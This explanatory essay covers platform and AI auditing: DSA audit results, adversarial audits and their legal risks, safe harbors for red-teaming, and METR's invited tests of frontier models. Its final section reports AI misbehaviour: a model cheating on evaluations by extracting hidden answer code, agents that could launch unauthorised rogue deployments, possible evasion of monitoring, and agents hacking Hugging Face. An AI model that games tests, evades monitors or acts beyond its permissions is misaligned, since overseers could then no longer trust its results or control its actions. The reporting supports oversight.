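The large audit firms do give their clients negative conclusions. In the 2025 reports, 43 percent of platforms failed the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to challenge the decision, up from 15 percent a year earlier. An auditor can check this kind of duty by comparing dates and reading message templates. The systemic-risk duties require more judgment, and X was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on them in the first round of audits.

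The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 percent may reflect real improvement, since platforms had a year to act on the first recommendations. But the percentages for individual duties cover only those on which the auditor reached a conclusion, four services were new, and X had replaced a critical auditor. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative conclusion to having the highest share of them. KPMG's counting method may explain part of that change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article.

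### One recommender-system finding, step by step

Article 27(3) of the DSA requires a platform that offers several versions of its recommender system to let users choose between them and change their choice at any time. An auditor therefore needs to check whether the control exists and whether using it changes what the user sees. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how the first-round auditors checked this at four platforms.

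KPMG tried to check whether TikTok's recommendations had responded appropriately to changes in users' settings throughout the audit period, not just on the day of the test. TikTok had changed its recommender systems during that period, and KPMG could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits in its evidence.

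At YouTube, EY asked the easier question of whether the settings influenced recommendations. It compared recommendations before and after a change of settings, found an influence, and gave a positive conclusion. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported checking that the control was available and easy to reach, and gave another positive conclusion on that basis.

These results reflect differences between the auditors more than differences between the platforms. TikTok's control may have worked as well as YouTube's, but KPMG tried to cover the whole period, which is harder and is what the regulation requires. The YouTube report doesn't measure how much the settings affected the output. A control that replaced one recommended video in fifty would "influence" the output, but few users would notice. If platforms get worse results when auditors are open about missing evidence, they have a reason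 to prefer auditors who look less closely.

A negative conclusion should mean that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule. An auditor who lacks evidence should give no conclusion and explain why. TikTok's result, however, does not prove a breach.

In the 2025 reports, no platform received a negative conclusion on any of the recommender-system duties. KPMG presents this as a marked improvement but says that many platforms still disclose too little about how they weight different parameters. TikTok kept the same auditor, so a change of firm cannot explain its better result. Better records at TikTok or a less demanding test could explain it.

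Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of four reports, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. But DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of eight platforms, found the same unevenness. Auditors judged all eight compliant with a duty on influencer marketing, even though they understood the duty differently and checked it with varying rigor.

In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. Holznagel found similar disclaimers in the KPMG and Deloitte reports and called EY's a white flag. Such a disclaimer is reasonable if it only means that passing the audit does not guarantee a well-behaved algorithm. It is much harder to defend for the systemic-risk duties, because the DSA requires platforms to assess the risks from their algorithms' design, and an auditor with no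 view on that design can hardly judge the assessment.

### Audits against the platform's own definitions

The DSA leaves many terms undefined, such as "without undue delay" and "directly and easily accessible", so platforms wrote their own definitions. According to Chapman, Snapchat considered a recommender control easily accessible if all users had it, while Pinterest's definition required a pop-up and access within one click. Both companies could pass their audits while giving users quite different controls.

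Such definitions can affect what an audit finds, as the Facebook audit shows. The DSA forbids advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Solarova and colleagues found that the Facebook audit treated a user's stated age as sufficient. Under that definition, a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult, so an auditor who applies it correctly will find no violation when the platform shows that child advertising based on profiling.

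Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel searched the Facebook report and found no place where EY had called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. He also notes that campaigners had criticized Facebook's option of a feed without profiling as "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice did not last. EY did not mention the problem.

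The rules encourage this deference to some extent. An introductory paragraph of the delegated regulation says that if a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Terzis and colleagues infer that a weak benchmark is unlikely to have serious consequences for the platform. Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, so they must decide what the law means. His reading fits the operative text better. Article 8 of the regulation allows "positive with comments" only if the auditor concludes that the platform complied with the duty itself, and meeting a benchmark based on a misreading of the duty does not establish that.

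Publishing the benchmarks is still useful. Readers of the Facebook report learned that Meta starts to suspend repeat offenders after seven violations in a year, and that the first suspension lasts 24 hours. Regulators and campaigners can now debate whether that is strict enough.

### Silence during investigations

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on systemic risk, manipulative design and the protection of minors. KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both firms explained that the Commission was investigating the platform and might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. If so, the threat of legal action, which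 should discourage false reports, is discouraging auditors from giving conclusions.

An open investigation does make it more likely that important evidence exists elsewhere, so the auditors' argument has some merit. But no auditor ever sees everything, and EY itself wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and the delegated regulation treats outside warning signs as a reason for more testing. Terzis and colleagues correctly predicted that auditors would avoid the hardest questions, though the auditors cited the investigations rather than the difficulty of the subject.

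FTI did not follow the coalition's advice. Although the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, FTI gave negative conclusions on two of the duties under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X said a separate assessment of its data-related risks existed but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, although it could also create risks.

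X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, another member of the coalition. BDO gave no conclusion on any duty under investigation and no negative conclusion on the rest, but its overall opinion was negative because so many investigations were open. EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram in that round and gave no overall opinion.

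X's change of auditor looks like opinion shopping. It replaced FTI, the only auditor that had given a negative conclusion on systemic risk duties, with a firm whose industry group advised silence on those duties, and the independence rules did not prevent this. However, companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, and FTI's findings may partly reflect X being less compliant than its competitors.

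When auditors give no conclusion on a duty, their judgment also cannot be checked against the Commission's later findings on that duty for the same period. KPMG, for example, gave no conclusion on TikTok's duty to keep a public archive of its advertisements, and TikTok later made binding commitments to the Commission that included such an archive, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its own advertisement archive. BDO's policy was to give no conclusion on duties under investigation, and the duties behind the fine had been under investigation since 2023. The fine also does not show whether FTI was right about systemic risk, because the Commission had not yet ruled on the duties concerning systemic risk.

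### Repairs within the existing law

The Commission could stop auditors from withholding conclusions by stating that an investigation does not excuse them from reaching one. It had not done so by December 2025. Auditors might still hedge, but they would have to report what they had tested and found.

The European Commission can also replace the platforms' definitions with its own. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, which say that a user's own statement of age is not enough to establish their age. The guidelines are not binding, and they interpret a broader duty than the ban on profiled advertising, but KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for audits of how platforms protect minors. No comparable framework exists for systemic risks, according to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026).

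Better methods are available too. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users with controlled behaviour and record what the algorithm shows them. Comparing two accounts that differ in only one setting would show how much that setting changes what users see. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends sampling posts for each type of risk and having people classify them under the relevant law. Posts collected before moderation show what users are trying to publish, while posts collected afterwards show what the platform missed. An auditor who collected posts only after moderation and found few violations could not tell whether the platform had moderated well or users had posted few violations to begin with.

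These measures would make a weak audit easier to recognize, but the platform would still choose the auditor. In a 2023 statement published by AlgorithmWatch, a group of civil-society organizations called for auditors to have funding that does not depend on demand from platforms. They also wanted researchers who have access to platform data under the DSA to be able to read unredacted audit reports. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators examine whether particular auditors consistently play down certain risks, and that auditors list the documents a platform refused to give them.

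Regular rotation of auditors, which other EU audit laws require, would shorten the relationship between auditor and client, but it would not have stopped X from dropping FTI after one year. To prevent this, the law would also need to set a minimum term, during which a platform could not dismiss its auditor without the Commission's consent.

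## Audits made without the company's consent

X had hired FTI, so it could replace FTI after an unfavorable audit. It had no such power over the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that collected posts from the platform without asking. X sued the CCDH in 2023. Adversarial auditors, who work without a company's consent, avoid the conflicts of interest that arise when the company pays for its own audit, but the company can cut off the access they depend on.

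### What outsiders have achieved

Facial-analysis software guesses attributes such as gender from a photograph. For the Gender Shades audit, published in February 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each by gender and skin type. They ran the photographs through the commercial services of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, and counted the mistakes. The audit was black-box, so it relied only on what the services returned for each photograph. WGBH News (2018) reported that all three services identified light-skinned men correctly about 99 percent of the time but misclassified between 21 and 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

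Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, describe a repeat of the test in August 2018, which added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
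| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not test, still made about as many mistakes as the named companies had made at the start. Without earlier results for these two, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of publicity from general progress in the field. But general progress should have helped Amazon too, and Megvii's improvement is hard to explain without the audit. The breakdown by group also mattered, because Amazon's error rate of only 8.7 percent across all the photographs hid higher rates for some groups.

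The audit also influenced government testing. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face-recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After Gender Shades, it measured them and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

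The companies' repairs may have been narrow, though. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon, the latter also publicly audited by then, had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task that outsiders had publicly tested. This suggests that companies may fix only what somebody has audited in public. A company can also use an outsider's method as advertising. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across all groups under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had obtained its photographs.

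### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Buolamwini and Gebru could choose their own test photographs, but researchers who want to learn which ads a platform shows to different people need help from those people. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The team combined this with Facebook's public data on ads and, from September 2020, published the results on a website called the Ad Observatory.

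Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent the two researchers a letter demanding that they stop using the extension and take down their results, according to Flux (2021). They continued, and in early August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. Edelson said this happened hours after the team told Facebook it was studying the spread of disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

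Facebook said it was protecting its users. Its public explanation, *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021), accused the team of unauthorized scraping (automated copying of data from a website) and cited a privacy program that Facebook ran under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* quotes a further accusation that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and links to user profiles.

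Edelson replied, in NYU Tandon's *Facebook boots NYU disinformation researchers off its platform*, that the team did not collect "anything that isn't an ad, that isn't public". Reporting by the news site Protocol helps reconcile the two accounts. It found that the people whose data Facebook was worried about were advertisers, including the public pages that ran political ads. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and said that the extension did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

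The FTC also rejected Facebook's use of the FTC's order. Samuel Levine, acting head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to object. The open letter *Standing with Laura Edelson in Support of Tech Industry Accountability Research* quotes his warning that "efforts to shield targeted advertising practices from scrutiny" ran counter to the agency's mission.

Facebook left the extension running but, The Markup reported, closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use Facebook's own public research tools. Closing the accounts without stopping the extension makes the company's privacy explanation harder to believe. The closures still disrupted the research. In mid-August, after the FTC's letter, Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had suspended their investigations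 into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol riot.

### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

Facebook also owns Instagram, where the German research and advocacy organization AlgorithmWatch had been running a similar project since March 2020. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded the posts in their own feeds. AlgorithmWatch compared what certain accounts had published with what volunteers saw, and estimated which kinds of pictures Instagram favored. Its early results, based on a few dozen accounts, suggested that pictures of women in swimwear or underwear were more likely to reach followers than pictures of food or landscapes. Facebook called the method flawed.

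In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting about its project, which collected data from volunteers' Instagram feeds. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said the project broke Instagram's ban on automated data collection. Facebook also said it broke EU privacy law, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch says Facebook threatened to move to "more formal engagement" if the matter was not resolved. AlgorithmWatch disputed both complaints but decided it could not risk a legal fight with a company of Facebook's size. It ended the project in July 2021 and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue in a form that complied with its terms.

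No court or regulator decided whether the project was legal. The privacy complaint was stronger here than against NYU, because ordinary Instagram users have more reason to expect privacy than political advertisers do. Because the data was deleted, nobody can now determine whether the finding about swimwear was right.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

For a February 2023 report on ten accounts that X had reinstated, CCDH used a free tool to collect posts through the platform's search function. It also used data from Brandwatch, a company licensed to analyze X's posts for paying customers. According to X, CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer and had borrowed the login of one, the European Climate Foundation. CCDH argued in its reports that hate speech and misinformation were thriving on the platform, and X claimed that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

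X sued for breach of its terms of service, which banned scraping without consent, and for interference with its Brandwatch contract. It also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. At a hearing, X's lawyer said the case was about "data security".

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024. FindLaw's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* begins with his view that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had conceded that it could not point to any lost revenue if CCDH had collected the posts but published nothing. California law also requires damages for breach of contract to be foreseeable when the contract is made, and X had not claimed that CCDH could have foreseen such losses when it opened an account in 2019.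 Goldman's *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* explains that Breyer struck out the contract claims under California's law against lawsuits meant to silence critics and dismissed the anti-hacking claim separately.

X appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported CCDH in court. Writing for the group, Gowri Nayar argues that X's reading of the anti-hacking law would make it illegal to share a password with a relative. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes a hearing, apparently in late September 2026, at which the judges seemed skeptical of X. One questioned X's theory of damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

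The dismissal gives other researchers limited protection. Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms of service, or whether a ban on scraping is enforceable against public-interest researchers. X lost on the issue of damages, which a company can specify in its terms. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day.

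### What US law forbids

Until recently, adversarial auditors in the United States had to worry that breaking a website's terms of service might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in excess of it, and some prosecutors and companies argued that a visitor who breaks the terms has no authorization. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, were among the academics who challenged this reading. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers. In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms in this way was not a crime under the act.

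The Supreme Court narrowed the act for the whole country a year later. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who had looked up a license plate in exchange for money. The court held that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive for using a database they are allowed to open is not enough. An article published by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, called the ruling a blow to the interpretation that companies had used against researchers. But the court left open whether a contract can put data off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

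The law is fairly favorable to auditors who collect data that anyone can see without logging in. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website Does Not* (2022) describes a ruling that the company hiQ had not broken the anti-hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's contract claim.

A later ruling weakened even the contract claim. In X's 2024 case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, the court held that federal copyright law overrode X's terms of use (Skadden 2024). Judge William Alsup reasoned that X was trying to give itself something like copyright over its users' posts. He also doubted that X was protecting anyone's privacy, since it was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" of posts for a fee (Courthouse News). The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a single trial judge.

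Auditors may also have to get past technical locks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office recommends exemptions. Security researchers already had one, and in 2023 a petitioner requested another for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters later widened the request to cover other kinds of trustworthiness. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that the companies' control over accounts and platforms was the main obstacle, which an exemption would not change.

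The Ad Observatory case supports that conclusion, because Facebook stopped Edelson and McCoy without a court order. The rulings described above all limit what a company can win by suing, but none requires it to keep a critic as a customer.

### Terms and bans at AI developers

AI developers have even more power over access than social media companies do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the prominent models require accounts and that their answers are not public. The court rulings on public web pages therefore offer little help to someone testing a chatbot.

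Longpre and colleagues compared the rules of seven developers in early 2024 and found that the terms of most popular systems prohibited the methods testers use, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. One of the authors, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or refund, which quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, the company threatened to recover from users any money it lost through their knowing infringement.

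These accounts come from the authors and their colleagues, so they are evidence that suspensions happen but do not show how common they are. The authors also point out a bias in the other direction, since the sample leaves out people who were deterred by the terms. Some researchers said they avoided the most sensitive subjects. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because anyone could download the weights and test them without an account that Meta could close. This suggests that the threat of a ban affects which companies' models researchers test as well as how many tests they run.

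Legal threats have been rarer. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case and alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

Companies' terms still vary widely. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that Anthropic's restrictions on inferring people's emotions and on deceptive techniques could hinder ordinary social science, because psychology experiments often involve some deception. Researchers who want to run the same experiment on several companies' models may find that only some of the companies allow it.

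### Safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer researchers two safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue anyone doing good-faith research, to treat the research as authorized under the anti-hacking law, and to waive any conflicting terms of use. Under the technical safe harbor, it would promise to try not to suspend researchers' accounts and to restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days.

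Researchers' protection depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which left researchers relying on the judgment of the company they were criticizing. Longpre and colleagues want good faith to be judged by the researcher's conduct, in court if necessary.

There are two proposed ways to handle researchers' accounts. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers, give them access under its own credentials, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could keep its normal suspension process but add an open appeals procedure, preferably with independent reviewers. The first option would fail if companies chose only friendly institutions as partners, a risk its proponents acknowledge.

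However, a company cannot waive criminal law. Producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many places, whatever the purpose, so a tester who checks whether an image generator will make them could break the law if it does. Only legislation or a statement from prosecutors could protect that tester. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law, but the policy may not cover researchers who study bias or harmful answers.

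Companies have responded slowly. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. A year later Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else sues. Adoption is voluntary, and a promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who has lost an account.

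The same article describes Anthropic's policy, which defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability and requires researchers to notify the company before they disclose it. Anthropic says that it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. This policy is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it suits a study of political bias much less well, because the study may have no single vulnerability to report and the public has no reason to wait for the result.

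### Reporting the flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to report it to someone who can fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by many of the people behind the safe-harbor proposal, proposes a reporting system modeled on software security. Researchers would file reports in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run programs to receive reports of any kind of flaw and would legally protect the people who send them. A coordination center would pass each report on to every company it might concern, since a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

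*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems and found that they had little in common. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only one of the 12 gave any guidance on sexual images of children. Developers told the team that, to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

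Longpre and colleagues built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, that asks for these details and can send one report to several developers and public databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organizations that helped develop it. The form should save researchers a good deal of work, and a company will find a report harder to ignore when others have copies. However, the form does not oblige developers to fix anything or prevent them from banning the sender.

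### A legal right to data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than a safe harbor. Its Article 40 requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to outside researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. To get data that is not public, a researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the request, the platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that objects must suggest an alternative. The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence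 yet of how well they work.

In the EU, both academics and nonprofit researchers can request publicly visible data directly from platforms. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing this access. It found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had sued CCDH in the United States for breaking a similar clause. In October 2025, the Commission had also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard for researchers to obtain.

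Article 40 covers only services on the Commission's list, so it gives no general right to test AI models. Journalists generally do not qualify unless they work with a research body. Applicants for non-public data must also explain in advance what they want to study, which gives the platform time to prepare.

A platform that supplies data to researchers can make mistakes. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that a data set Facebook had given to academics left out about half of its US users. An Italian researcher found the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published separately. Data collected without a platform's help, like the data NYU and AlgorithmWatch collected, can be used to check the data the platform provides.

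### Would a safe harbor protect attackers?

Companies ban attempts to defeat their safeguards because criminals also make such attempts, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The legal safe harbor handles this problem well because it protects only people who followed the rules. HackerOne, for example, excludes research done for extortion. Someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud gets no protection, and the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service was never likely to deter that person.

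The technical safe harbor, which exempts researchers' accounts from suspension, is riskier. When an account requests instructions for a weapon, the developer cannot tell from the messages who is typing, and an exempt account would be valuable to steal. For the most dangerous subjects, it seems wiser to let the developer suspend the account first and hear an appeal afterwards, even though this will interrupt some honest work. For researchers who need to send thousands of such requests, advance approval by a university makes more sense.

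Publishing the findings is a separate worry. Ninety days may be long enough to fix a hosted model, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of computers. Longpre and colleagues allow for stricter rules on the most dangerous findings, and researchers can often describe a weakness without printing the exact words that exploit it.

### Would it expose users' data?

Facebook had reason to be nervous about researchers. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's quiz app collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it but were friends of people who had. The FTC order that Facebook cited against NYU came out of that scandal.

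The privacy risk depends on what a project collects. Ad Observer copied advertisements, which sponsors had paid to show people. AlgorithmWatch's add-on recorded posts by people who had not agreed to take part, which calls for more care, such as removing names early and storing as little as possible. The Knight Institute (2020), a free-speech organization at Columbia University, had proposed in 2018 that Facebook add a safe harbor with privacy conditions to its terms, so Facebook had a proposal for protecting both research and privacy before it closed the NYU accounts. People who test a chatbot with their own prompts usually see nobody else's data, so privacy is a weak reason to refuse them protection.

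### What outsiders still cannot see

Even a researcher with full legal protection can see only what a customer sees. If a chatbot refuses a request, the researcher often cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the message. This matters because someone who obtained the model without the filter might get an answer. The company can also change the model between tests without announcing it, so if the researcher cannot reproduce a flaw, the company may have fixed it or may only have changed something else.

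Outsiders also struggle to measure how often a problem occurs. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts about self-harm and receives three dangerous answers. This proves that the fault exists, but not how many real users have received such answers, because the researcher wrote the prompts and only the company has the real conversations. Volunteers who donate their data help, but people who install a research tool are unlikely to be typical users.

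Finally, adversarial auditors can test only what a company has released. They cannot examine a model before launch, when its faults would be easiest to fix, or a more capable model that the developer uses only internally.

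## Outside testing of frontier models by invitation

Some frontier developers invite outsiders to test a model before its release, or to examine models that only the company's staff use. The best-documented of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own). Apollo Research focuses on deception and SecureBio on biological risks.

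METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models without the companies' involvement. None covered a Google model. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing in its documents but does not name the testers, so outsiders know much less about its arrangements.

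### From contract to report

A test by invitation usually starts with a confidential contract. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators almost always negotiated each contract separately, and regulators and the public rarely saw the terms on scope, access or publication. METR now summarizes its main terms in its reports, which makes its work easier to follow than that of most evaluators.

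In June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access through an API (an interface for programs to send queries) to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI also provided written answers about its main safety claims.

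METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
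|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under examination.

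GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehavior. If a later model appeared to behave better, it might have improved or it might have learned to evade monitoring. METR wrote that a test before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR's informal understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

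Anthropic had similar control in September, when METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5. METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It drafted a summary for the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic reviewed and edited the summary, and METR approved the final version. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, so this was not an audit in the sense of a check against a standard.

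### METR's pilot at four companies

Testing one model just before release reveals little about how a company uses AI internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how fast capabilities were growing. METR ran its own tests, combined the results with the companies' information and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company. After the companies had decided which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication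 date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. None of the four companies had the right to veto this conclusion.

The companies did have other protections. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the disclosures, so readers would not know if a fifth had taken part and withdrawn. Companies could also redact or anonymize their information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

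METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is ordinary caution. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This matters more to readers, since a regulator or a customer would especially want to know which of the four was doing worst. METR stands by its findings but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

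### Time, access and staff since January

In January, evaluators typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. Brundage and colleagues thought that shortages of time and resources might be the most significant barrier to rigorous testing, and contrasted this with the months that aviation certification takes. The ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 fall in the same range, so the time for testing before release has barely increased since January.

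Evaluators seem to get somewhat more time when no release date is approaching. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week placements, at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor each company's internal agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

An evaluator can sometimes get more time by pointing out what is missing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises for two days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team's first report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and its second noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back after each report, for six days in total,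 and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts.

OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and excluded its own inquiry and planned repairs. METR could therefore report in detail on what the agents had done, but not on whether OpenAI had responded adequately.

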